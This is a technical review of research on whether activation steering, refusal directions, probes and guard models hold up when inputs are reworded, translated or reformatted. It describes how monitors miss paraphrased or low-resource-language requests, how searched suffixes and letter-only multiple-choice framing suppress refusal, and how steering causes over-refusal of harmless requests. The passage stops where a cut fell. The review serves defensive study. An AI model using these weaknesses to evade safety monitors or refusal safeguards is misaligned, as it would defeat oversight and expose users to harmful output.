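# Whether inference-time safety interventions survive paraphrase and format changes of inputs

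## What the interventions do and what rewording changes

Inference-time safety interventions act on a large language model while it runs, without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. Some push the model's internal state towards a behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests. Others monitor that state, or the text going in and out, and flag anything that looks harmful. Much of their appeal is that they need no retraining and developers can switch them off. Google DeepMind already uses one kind in user-facing versions of its Gemini models to detect cyberattack requests, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind those detectors.

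Developers build these measures from a limited set of example prompts. Users may write the same requests differently, such as as a question, as a command, in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data), or with typos. A measure that works on the developer's examples may not work on these versions.

### Where each measure acts

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers. At every layer, the model computes a vector (a list of up to several thousand numbers) for each token. These vectors are called activations. The model uses the last token's vector from the final layer to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities.

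Steering changes the activations partway up. It adds a fixed vector v, the steering vector, at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model computed, α sets the strength of the intervention, and h′ is what the next layer receives. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, describe the method in three steps: choose a concept, compute a vector for it, and add the vector during generation. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions in activation space. Ostermann and colleagues assume only that this holds approximately, and they acknowledge that it may not hold uniformly across tasks, layers and models.

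An activation probe leaves h alone and reads it. The simplest kind multiplies each number in h by a learned weight and adds up the results:

s = w·h

If the score s exceeds a threshold τ, the system blocks or flags the input. Kramár and colleagues take activations from a middle layer, and their simplest probe averages w·h over all the tokens in the prompt. The model already computes these activations, so the check adds almost no computation. They estimate that their better probes use less than 1/10,000 of the compute needed to have a language model classify the input.

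The alternative that takes more compute is a guard model, a separate model that reads a prompt, a response or an agent's proposed action as text and labels it safe or unsafe. It has no single v or w to inspect, but *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) documents that its labels can also flip under natural paraphrase.

### How a set of prompts becomes a direction

The standard way to get a steering vector is difference in means. Take a set of prompts P that show the behaviour and a set N that do not, run the model on both, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

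v = (average of h over P) − (average of h over N)

The same difference can serve as the w of a probe. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common but keeps every difference between them, including unintended ones. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) write in *AutoLexSteer* that features such as length, syntax, overlapping words and answer format can enter the direction this way. They discard any pair of word lists whose lengths differ by more than two tokens.

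In a made-up example with two coordinates, the first measures how harmful a request is and the second how much it sounds like a command. A developer collects two harmful prompts, both commands, at (3, 3) and (5, 3), and two harmless ones, both questions, at (0, 0) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 3) and (1, 0), so the difference is w = (3, 3). Taking the dot product of each prompt with w gives scores of 18 and 24 for the harmful prompts and 0 and 6 for the harmless ones. The developer sets the threshold at 12, halfway between the two average scores, and the probe classifies all four prompts correctly.

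The next example rewords one prompt of each type without changing its content. The last column shows a probe built from balanced data, in which every prompt appears once as a command and once as a question. The wording coordinate cancels out in this data, so the direction becomes (3, 0), and the halfway threshold is 7.5.

| Input | Position | w = (3, 3), threshold 12 | w = (3, 0), threshold 7.5 |
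|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request as a command (training prompt) | (3, 3) | 18, flagged | 9, flagged |
| Same request as a question | (3, 0) | 9, missed | 9, flagged |
| Harmless request as a question (training prompt) | (2, 0) | 6, passed | 6, passed |
| Same request as a command | (2, 3) | 15, wrongly flagged | 6, passed |

With the skewed direction, the harmful question scores below the harmless command, so no threshold can flag the question without also flagging the command. Steering with the same vector would push every activation as far along the wording axis as along the axis the developer cares about.

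*Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) treats a paraphrase as a shift along "nuisance directions", so that the activation h becomes h + n, where n carries surface form but no meaning. A linear probe's score then changes by w·n. In the example, n is (0, −3) and the score drops by 9. Only movement along w affects the score, so a small shift in that direction can be enough to lose a detection, while a large perpendicular shift does no harm.

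The toy example is contrived, since real activations have thousands of coordinates, none of them labelled. But the same problem can occur in real models when the training prompts are skewed. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built vectors for ten concepts, once from prompts with a natural spread of topics and once from sets deliberately skewed so that about 90% of the examples came from a single topic cluster. Each vector was the concept's average minus the average of all the class averages, a close relative of difference in means. With the skewed prompts, its cosine similarity to the topic direction (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular) reached 0.849, compared with 0.71 in the toy example. The steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Deleting the topic component by hand brought the score back to 0.583,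 which is good evidence that this component caused the drop. The results don't show how often ordinary training sets have this problem, because the skew was heavy and the planted feature was topic, not wording.

The main one-billion-parameter model in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) answered "entailment" to every logic problem, so it succeeded only where that was the correct label. A vector built from its successes and failures therefore captured the label, even though nobody had planted a link between the label and success. Applying the vector only to the kinds of problem the model had been failing raised accuracy to 100%, but applying it to rules the model already handled cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% by forcing false "contradiction" answers.

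Prompt format also affects function vectors, which sum the outputs of the few model components with the most effect on a task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one set of prompts was open-ended and the other multiple-choice. In one test on Llama-3.1-70B, the target was the opposite of "salty". The vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while the multiple-choice vector raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53. Opiełka and colleagues also found other components whose vectors raised the probability of "sweet" from all three formats they tried, though with smaller gains overall. So the model does have a representation of the concept that mostly doesn't depend on format, but the usual way of choosing components misses it.

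### How far rewording moves the activations

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measured the gap between prompts with the same meaning. In Llama-3.2-3B the distance between their activations starts near 0 in the early layers and grows to about 70. The distance matters because, to a first approximation, it limits how much the output can change:

|change in log-probability of a token| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖difference in activations‖

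The gradient measures how steeply that log-probability responds to the activation. When Liu and Chu forced the difference to zero at a chosen layer, outputs became less sensitive to the prompt, so the difference is at least part of the cause of that sensitivity. Typos changed activations most, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by replacing one to three words with synonyms. They attribute this to tokenisation, because a typo breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Testing a safeguard only on clean paraphrases would therefore miss the changes that moved activations most. However, their largest model has four billion parameters. Activations also tend to become larger in norm with depth, so some of the growth may simply reflect that increase.

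Paraphrasing appears less disruptive by a different measure. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares the pattern of similarities among sentences in one model with the pattern in another. Feeding paraphrases to one of the two models lowered the agreement only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the word order lowered it to 0.22. Paraphrases also moved closer to the original sentences in deeper layers. These results probably don't conflict with Liu and Chu's, because the broad arrangement of meanings can survive a rewording even when each individual activation moves, and a probe with a badly aligned w will register that movement.

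### Paraphrase, format change and search

An ordinary paraphrase rewords a request the way another user might, keeping its meaning. A format change keeps the content but alters the layout, for example by replacing an open question with multiple choice, writing the request as JSON or code, or using a different chat template. An adversarial rewording may look just like a paraphrase, but someone found it by searching for a variant that makes the safeguard fail.

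Research on ordinary prompt sensitivity already studies formatting changes, paraphrases and worst-case prompts separately, as the review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) shows. One line of research varies only separators, capitals and spacing. Another, covering 20 models and 39 tasks, varies the phrasing and finds that paraphrases change how the models rank. A third searches for the worst prompt, and found a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

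Confusing average performance with worst-case performance makes safeguards look much better or much worse than they are. If a detector misses 2% of the paraphrases of a harmful request, it does fairly well against ordinary users. But someone who tries 50 paraphrases, each with an independent 2% chance of being missed, will get at least one past the detector 64% of the time. Real paraphrases aren't independent, so the true figure will differ, but a detector that rarely misses random paraphrases can still often fail against someone searching for one it misses.

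### Models wobble without any intervention

Some of the instability in a safety test comes from the underlying model. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) tested four models on seven question-answering tasks and collected 140,000 answers. Each question was put into five wrappers, including a plain instruction, strict JSON and labelled fields. The index is the accuracy under the best wrapper minus the accuracy under the worst. Averaged over tasks, it ranged from 0.024 for Qwen-2.5-72B to 0.763 for Phi-4.

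Most of that spread has little to do with knowledge. Under the JSON wrapper, Phi-4 opened 85.3% of its answers with a code-formatting mark that the instructions forbade. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of its answers and marked the rest wrong. Mehta also cut every answer off at 24 tokens, which leaves little room for a wrapper that asks for reasoning first. The models are old, and four are too few to show whether size explains the difference. The scoring problem also applies to safety tests, where a program that can't parse a refusal may wrongly record it as a failure.

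Not every rewording shifts behaviour. *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, a 2026 study of decision-making in language models, paraphrased its prompts and dropped any rewrite that either of two judges rejected. On the 262 prompts that remained, it detected no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models.

### Behaviour, added effect and threshold

When a safeguard seems to fail on a reworded input, the problem can be in the model's final behaviour, the effect the intervention adds, or the threshold that turns a score into a decision.

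With steering, a paraphrase can change the model's behaviour even when the intervention's effect stays the same. Let m be the logit of a refusal minus the logit of compliance, so that the model refuses when m is above zero, and suppose steering adds 2 to m on every input. An original prompt that starts at 1 ends at 3, and the model refuses. A paraphrase that starts at −3 ends at −1, and the model complies. Conversely, if the paraphrase starts at 4 and steering adds nothing, the model refuses, and the refusal counts as a success that steering did not produce. A fair test therefore has to separate the model's own instability under rewording from the intervention's. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) isolates the added effect by varying the steering strength and taking the slope of the average m against it.

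Detectors need different measures. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it misses. Raising the score threshold for flagging an input lowers the false-positive rate but raises the false-negative rate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

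The toy probe with w = (3, 3) shows why both AUROC and the error rate at a fixed threshold matter. If every user writes questions, the harmful requests score 9 and 15 and the harmless ones 0 and 6. AUROC is 1, but the threshold of 12 misses half the harmful requests. If every user writes commands, AUROC is again 1, but the probe flags half the harmless requests. The ranking gets worse only when harmful requests arrive as questions and harmless ones as commands, which lowers AUROC to 0.5.

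Some real directions still rank inputs about as well after rewording. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), one detector's AUROC stayed within 0.008 of 0.947 when the same rule and scenario came with a paraphrased instruction, a terse one or the model's own chat template. This is encouraging for changes to the surrounding instruction, but it doesn't show how the detector would have performed at a fixed threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor for AI agents had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of its targets at a threshold set for 5% false positives.

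In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set a detector to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. On prompts from real users, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it monitored. Those prompts differ in content as well as wording, so the result does not isolate the effect of paraphrase. Resetting the threshold on real-user prompts brought false positives back to around 5% but revealed large gaps in detection. For one family of attacks on Llama-3, the detector caught 0.2% despite an AUROC of 0.918. On Llama-2, it caught 11% of the same family at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of it at 7.6%. The Llama-2 scores are so close to the threshold that lowering them slightly through rewording could prevent detection.

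## Refusal directions across wordings, languages and answer formats

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal direction is the direction in a model's activation space that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. Developers can add this direction to the activations as a steering vector to make refusal more likely. They usually compute the vector from plain English requests. Researchers have tested it in other languages, compared it with vectors for other kinds of refusal, and studied what happens to it when a question becomes multiple choice.

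### Extracting the direction

The standard method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, who studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). For each model, they took 128 harmful instructions from public safety test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They recorded activations at the tokens just after each instruction, which are part of the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. At each of these positions in every layer, they computed the difference in means by subtracting the mean activation for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones.

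Llama-3.1-8B has five such positions and 32 layers, so this method yields 160 candidate vectors. Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate on 32 more instructions of each type. They kept the one that best induced refusal when added and prevented it when removed, while changing the model's other behaviour little. The example prompts therefore affect both the averages and the choice of candidate. The template also affects the result, because it determines which tokens are at the positions where the developer reads the activations.

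When Arditi and colleagues added the chosen vector to every token's activations at the layer it came from, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the vector's direction from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. They conclude that a single direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models.

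"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes itself as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract the direction. It says its extraction method relies on several heuristics and is probably not optimal, and that the finding may not carry over to larger or proprietary models. It also leaves open what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes its effect, but it could represent harm or danger instead.

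That last uncertainty matters for rewording because a direction that tracks harmful content should respond to that content however the user phrases it, while one that tracks the decision to refuse may disappear whenever some other feature of the prompt prevents that decision. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises later work by Zhao and colleagues that found both a harmfulness direction at the instruction itself and a refusal direction at the template tokens after it. A model can still represent a request as harmful when it no longer refuses it.

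In a small test on a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues appended a random string to 128 harmful instructions, and the model's activations stayed strongly aligned with the refusal direction. A string of the same length, found by searching for one that made refusal fail, reduced the alignment to about the level seen with harmless instructions. This is a clear example of a safeguard signal that survives an arbitrary edit but not a searched one, though it comes from one model and one searched string.

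### Always on, or only when an input looks harmful

The simplest safeguard adds the refusal direction to every input. *AlphaSteer* (2025) defines this direction as the average activation on prompts the model refuses minus the average on prompts it complies with. Arditi and colleagues instead group prompts by whether the request is harmful. The two definitions give nearly the same direction for a model that refuses almost all harmful requests, but they differ more for a model that refuses fewer of them.

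The always-on version has an obvious problem, which the yoga example illustrates. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, put a switch in front of the vector. They compute a second vector c, the condition vector, from harmful and harmless prompts. While the model runs, the system measures how similar the current activation is to c and adds the refusal vector v only if the similarity s passes a threshold θ:

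h′ = h + f(s)·αv, where f(s) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't

Here s is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c, which equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. In practice, Lee and colleagues first pass the projection through a tanh function, so the match is not exact. An automated search picks the layer, the threshold and whether the switch fires above or below it. For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the switch uses layer 7 and fires when s is below 0.048.

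To build the condition vector, Lee and colleagues generated 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories and paired each prompt with a random Alpaca instruction. For the refusal vector, they combined 100 Alpaca instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers. They tested on 450 harmful prompts from the Sorry-Bench benchmark and 500 unseen Alpaca instructions. Refusal of harmful prompts rose from 45.8% to 90.7% in Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B, from 53.1% to 86.2% in OLMo SFT and from 19.3% to 83.3% in Hermes 2 Pro. Refusal of harmless prompts rose by at most 2.2 percentage points. Adding the same refusal vector without the condition vector raised refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts.

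These are good results, but the harmless prompts came from Alpaca in both training and testing, and the harmful ones never did, so the condition vector could partly be detecting Alpaca's style. A later experiment in the same paper reduces this worry. Lee and colleagues rewrote 1,300 Alpaca prompts to bring in topics such as legal advice or hate speech, and condition vectors for the separate topics still worked. But the rewrites deliberately changed the content, so they don't show how the switch handles a true paraphrase. Lee and colleagues also describe the process as robust to small perturbations of the data used to build the vectors.

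Rewording a prompt can defeat a conditional safeguard in two ways. It can move the activation across the threshold θ so that the switch doesn't fire, and the model behaves as if it had no safeguard. Or the switch can fire, but the added vector can be too weak to make the model refuse that prompt. An always-on vector avoids the first failure but causes refusals of ordinary requests.

### One English vector in other languages

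Translation changes nearly every token while keeping the meaning, so it tests a refusal direction harder than most paraphrases do. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated English harmful and harmless prompts into 13 other languages. By "safety-aligned" they mean languages in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests. Before any steering, refusal varied widely by model and language. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.9% of 572 harmful prompts in English, 25.0% in Japanese, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma-2-9B answered 0.4% in English and 56.6% in Yoruba.

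For each language, Wang and colleagues identified the words that typically open a refusal and scored each training prompt by

refusal score = log P(refusal openings) − log P(everything else)

Wang and colleagues dropped harmful prompts with a negative refusal score, so that the averages would capture refusal, and then extracted a direction using Arditi and colleagues' method. Removing the English direction greatly reduced refusal in every safety-aligned language they tested, and removing directions from German, Chinese or Thai had the same effect. They attribute this to the directions from different languages being roughly parallel.

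Adding the refusal vector, as a safeguard would, also worked across languages. In Gemma-2-9B, the English vector cut compliance with harmful prompts to 0% in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where compliance fell from 58% to 28%. German and Thai vectors did about as well as the English one. The experiment measured only responses to harmful prompts. Adding the vector also makes models refuse harmless English requests, so it may have caused heavy refusal of ordinary requests in some of the languages where compliance fell to 0%. A guard model, WildGuard, judged the responses after they were translated back into English, so translation errors could enter twice.

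The conditional version may be less reliable outside English. In the same study, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score to measure how well harmful and harmless prompts separate in activation space. The score is near 1 when two groups form tight, distant clusters and near 0 when they overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.496 for English and between 0.218 and 0.241 for German, Chinese and Thai. Harmful prompts that the model answered sat between the two clusters. An English vector can therefore steer the model in the right direction in German while a switch trained on English is less reliable at detecting when to apply it. The score is an imperfect guide, because Yoruba scored 0.317, higher than German, despite being by far the least safe language.

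In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) pointed out that only one of the 14 languages, Yoruba, was clearly low-resource, meaning that it has little text and few tools for training models. She repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Farsi). The table gives each language's silhouette score and the share of harmful prompts the model answered before and after she added the English vector. The silhouette score for English on the same model was 0.356.

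| Language of the prompt | Answered before | Answered after | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

The English vector prevents many harmful answers in Bashkir and Tajik, but more than two in five remain. The representations of harmful and harmless prompts in these languages also overlap almost completely at the layer Ivanova examined. Conditional steering would probably do worse in these languages than the table suggests, unless another layer separates the two kinds of prompt better.

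Ivanova also extracted directions from the new languages and removed each in turn as a causal test. Raw rates mislead here, because a model that already answers 92% of harmful Tajik prompts has little room to answer more. She therefore measured how much of the remaining room each removal used up:

Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

where c is the share of harmful prompts answered. The English and Belarusian directions mostly transferred, although the Belarusian one scored only 0.13 on Bashkir. The Bashkir direction scored 0.01 on English and −1.30 on Bashkir itself, which means that the model answered fewer harmful prompts after the removal than before. The Tajik direction scored 0.00 on Tajik. Ivanova concludes that neither direction reliably changes refusal in any language tested. For Tajik this is a little too strong, since her published rates work out to 0.63 on Belarusian and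 0.30 on English. "Weak and erratic" fits better than "absent".

A language may produce a bad direction because the model refuses too few harmful prompts in it. The method needs refused prompts, and in Bashkir the model refuses only about one in eight harmful ones, so the averages may be noisy. The choice of layer may also matter. At layer 30, where Ivanova took the English direction, the Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to it, with a cosine of about −0.01. The two matched best at around layers 35 to 40, and for Tajik the best match came at layers 20 to 25. Some of the failure might therefore come from using the wrong layer, which developers could fix. The evidence comes from one model, and Ivanova relied on her Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the machine translations and was least confident about the Bashkir. A clumsy translation could make a harmful request harder for the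 model to recognise.

A refusal vector extracted from English prompts should work in languages where the model already refuses fairly well, but help only partly where it doesn't. Extracting a separate vector from the weaker language may not help. Guard models also work better in some languages than in others. The translation results are mildly encouraging for ordinary English paraphrases, since rewording a prompt usually changes it less than translating it does. But these experiments don't cover format changes, because each translated prompt was still an open request that the model could refuse in its own words.

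### Eleven directions with much the same effect

If refusal had a single direction, it shouldn't matter much which refused prompts a developer used to find it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* with eleven sets of prompts. Some covered safety topics such as hate speech and crime. Others covered requests that a model should decline because they are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat it as a person. One set contained harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. For each set, they computed a direction as the difference in means between 32 prompts of that kind and 32 benign ones.

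In Gemma-2-9B, the eleven directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Small samples don't explain these differences, because when Joad and colleagues drew fresh samples of 32 and 32 from the same category, the resulting directions had cosine similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99.

The result means that a vector built from crime prompts, for example, points in a different direction from one built from unanswerable questions. These categories differ in the reason for refusing, so the result doesn't mean that each new phrasing of a request needs its own direction.

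Yet the vectors all had nearly the same effect when Joad and colleagues added them. The test used 200 prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model handled exactly half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones correctly. Depending on the vector, the steered Gemma model refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the benign ones. Accuracy stayed at about 50% because the model newly refused about as many benign prompts as harmful ones. Some of the similarity is unavoidable at these strengths, since any vectors that make a model refuse nearly everything will produce similar results. Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at lower strengths, although the vectors from non-safety categories take effect a little more gradually.

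The style of the refusal did change. Steering Gemma with the vector derived from prompts that treat it as a person produced refusals about being an AI, whatever the request. The vector derived from incomplete requests mostly produced complaints that the request was unclear. A test that counts only refusals would not detect this difference. A user who asks for something dangerous and gets "I don't understand" may well rephrase the request.

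Removing the directions had less uniform effects. On a mixed pool of harmful prompts, removing one category's direction usually left most refusals in place, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven sets eliminated most refusals in all three models. Joad and colleagues explain this using sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation as a few active features from a large learned list. They found that many kinds of refusal share a core of features, while other features are specific to a topic or style. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that whole families of directions can each control refusal.

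This supports collecting several kinds of refused prompts when building a safeguard. It gives little reason to expect that a better choice of direction would prevent refusals of harmless requests. Preventing those depends on the switch and the choice of strength.

### How a multiple-choice prompt avoids refusal

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) studied a format change that gives the model much less opportunity to refuse. Chen and colleagues had already reported that 14 models complied more often when harmful requests were posed as multiple-choice questions, but every option in their questions was harmful. Epifantsev and colleagues used ordinary exam questions with one correct answer, and examined the models' internals to see what happened to the refusal.

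Their questions came from WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 four-option questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They made an open-ended version of each question by deleting the options, and reworded the 830 that no longer made sense without them. Llama-3.1-8B answered every open-ended question ten times and Qwen3-8B eight times. Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%, so most of these questions don't trigger refusal in either format. The useful cases are those Llama refused in at least six of its ten open-ended runs.

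In multiple-choice form, the models almost never refused even the questions they had refused in open-ended form. They answered these correctly about as often as questions they had never refused, so they had the knowledge in both cases and only the refusal had disappeared. However, the two conditions differed in more than the answer options. The multiple-choice prompt told the model to output only a letter, while the open-ended prompt asked for an accurate answer. Epifantsev and colleagues also scored refusal differently, by checking whether the most likely first token was a letter in the multiple-choice condition and by matching refusal phrases in the open-ended one.

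The researchers used a tuned lens to see when each answer takes shape. The lens is a small trained map that estimates the final next-token probabilities from a middle layer's activation. On multiple-choice prompts in Llama, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, and did so equally for questions the model would otherwise refuse. On open-ended prompts, the researchers tracked the probability of the word "I", which opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals and only 1.7% of its other responses. This probability climbed gradually from about layer 11, and climbed further for questions Llama usually refused. It did not climb this way on the multiple-choice versions.

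Next they compared the activations with a refusal direction they had extracted from a separate set of prompts. At layer 11 in Llama, the usually refused questions had a cosine similarity with that direction of 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and about 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple-choice form. Harmless control prompts scored 0.03, and plainly harmful requests scored 0.34. On this measure, the multiple-choice versions were close to the harmless prompts, exceeding their score by at most about a tenth as much as the open-ended versions did.

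Epifantsev and colleagues interpret these results as a race in which the quick choice of a letter suppresses the slower build-up of refusal. The timing only partly fits this interpretation, because the gap in cosine similarity already exists at layer 11, several layers before the letter emerges. The jump at layers 15 to 18 therefore can't have caused the gap.

Epifantsev and colleagues also tested causation by switching off attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They ranked the heads by how strongly each one directly promotes the four answer letters, then switched off the top ten in Llama. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to between 0.64 and 0.65, and the probability of the refusal opening, their proxy for refusal, rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed little.

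This effect is small, since the correct letter was still about 13 times as likely as the refusal opening afterwards. The rise could also come from the fact that probabilities must sum to 1. Weakening all four letters raises the probability of every other token, including "I", even if the refusal signal inside the model hasn't changed. The random heads don't control for this, because switching them off left the letters about as strong as before. The experiment shows that the letters crowd out refusal at the output, but it is weaker evidence that choosing a letter stops refusal from forming.

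A simpler experiment in the same paper is more convincing. It varies one part of the prompt at a time, using 154 questions that Llama usually refuses in open-ended form and answers correctly in multiple-choice form. When the prompt contained only the question and its options, the refusal opening had a probability of about 0.5. Adding a sentence that announced a multiple-choice question left it between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding the instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. The effect was the same for three wordings of the instruction, and whether it appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. The drop in refusal therefore comes mostly from the demand for a bare letter, and the list of options has little effect by itself. Other strict output formats might have a similar effect, but this experiment tested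 only letters.

Qwen3-8B responded to the letter-only instruction in the same way, but its other results offer only suggestive support. Its cosine similarities clustered near zero in both formats, the two groups compared contained only 40 and 27 refused questions, and switching off heads did not restore refusal. Both models are also small.

### Format and other safety scores

Format also affects larger models on measures other than refusal. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 220 matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The safety questions covered social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Two sets of factual questions served as comparisons. Higher scores are better on all measures.

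| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Open-ended minus multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Factual recall about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

On average across models, all three safety scores were higher in the open-ended format, general knowledge scores were lower, and the difference in factual recall was not statistically significant. The effect of format varied widely between models. On sycophancy, Opus 4.6 scored 32.9 points higher in the open-ended format, while GPT-5.2 scored only 2.9 points higher.

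As in the refusal study, models look less safe under multiple choice, but the two results may have little else in common. None of the questions in this comparison tests whether a model refuses a harmful request. Also, a program read the multiple-choice letters while a language model judged the open answers, so each gap between formats mixes a change in behaviour with a change in scoring. The drop on MMLU suggests that the judge was not generous on every benchmark, but each benchmark had its own judging instructions, so it may still have been generous on some.

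Format can also change inside a product without anyone rewording the prompt. Gringras tested scaffolds, the software that wraps a model and manages its calls. One scaffold split each question into pieces for separate calls, usually dropping the answer options, and then combined the answers. Safety scores fell by 7.3 points on average across six models and four benchmarks. On 200 questions, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss in four models but none in Llama 4. A steering vector in such a product would act on the rewritten pieces, which may differ greatly from the prompts its developer used.

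### Would adding the vector restore refusal?

If a multiple-choice prompt barely activates the refusal direction, the obvious remedy is to add that direction back. Epifantsev and colleagues found that adding it on ordinary requests increased refusals. Removing it on multiple-choice prompts barely changed the probabilities of the answer letters, which is unsurprising when there was so little of it to remove. They give no figures for adding it on multiple-choice prompts, which would test whether it could work as a safeguard there.

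The closest evidence is a 2023 experiment, described by Arditi and colleagues, in which Panickssery and colleagues built a refusal vector from multiple-choice answers. The vector changed refusal on multiple-choice questions but not in long-form replies. Steering can therefore affect refusal under multiple choice, at least with a vector made for that format. A vector built from open-ended requests would have to transfer the other way, to multiple choice. There is reason to doubt that it would, because Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors from the two formats were nearly perpendicular.

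The probabilities in the head experiment give a rough idea of the push required. Before the intervention, the correct letter had a probability of about 0.77 and the refusal opening about 0.0075. The gap between their logits is

ln(0.77 / 0.0075) ≈ 4.6

so steering would have to raise the refusal opening by more than 4.6 relative to the letter before the model preferred to refuse. A vector that added 2 would leave the letter about 14 times as likely. (These are average probabilities, so individual questions will differ.) A strong enough vector would probably manage it, given how Joad and colleagues got models to refuse nearly everything. But an always-on vector of that strength would probably also block a harmless geography quiz.

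Conditional steering could avoid this if its switch still detected that the question was hazardous. A switch based on the refusal direction would have difficulty doing so, because the values for hazardous multiple-choice questions (about 0.035) and harmless prompts (0.03) are close. Lee and colleagues' condition vector may work better, because it averages over all the prompt's tokens and is meant to detect harmful content, which models can represent separately from refusal. Neither study reports how often such a switch activates on hazardous multiple-choice questions, or on harmless ones with the same letter-only instruction.

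## Steering vectors applied to reworded questions

The refusal experiments changed the language of a prompt or the format of its answer. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, kept both fixed and changed individual words and letters in the question. Steering lost effect on the reworded questions, but the loss was modest in three of the five models, and much of the apparent failure existed before any rewording. These figures support a narrower conclusion than Le and Le's, which is that steering broke down across nearly all their models and methods and that the weakness is structural.

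### How Le and Le built the vectors and reworded the questions

The questions come from a public collection by Anthropic and cover six personas, or traits a model might show: religion following, conscientiousness, self-improvement, alliance building, impact maximisation and self-awareness. Each persona has 1,000 yes/no questions, and the answer that expresses the trait is "yes" for some and "no" for others. Le and Le used 800 questions per persona to make the vectors and 100 to test them. The five models range from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

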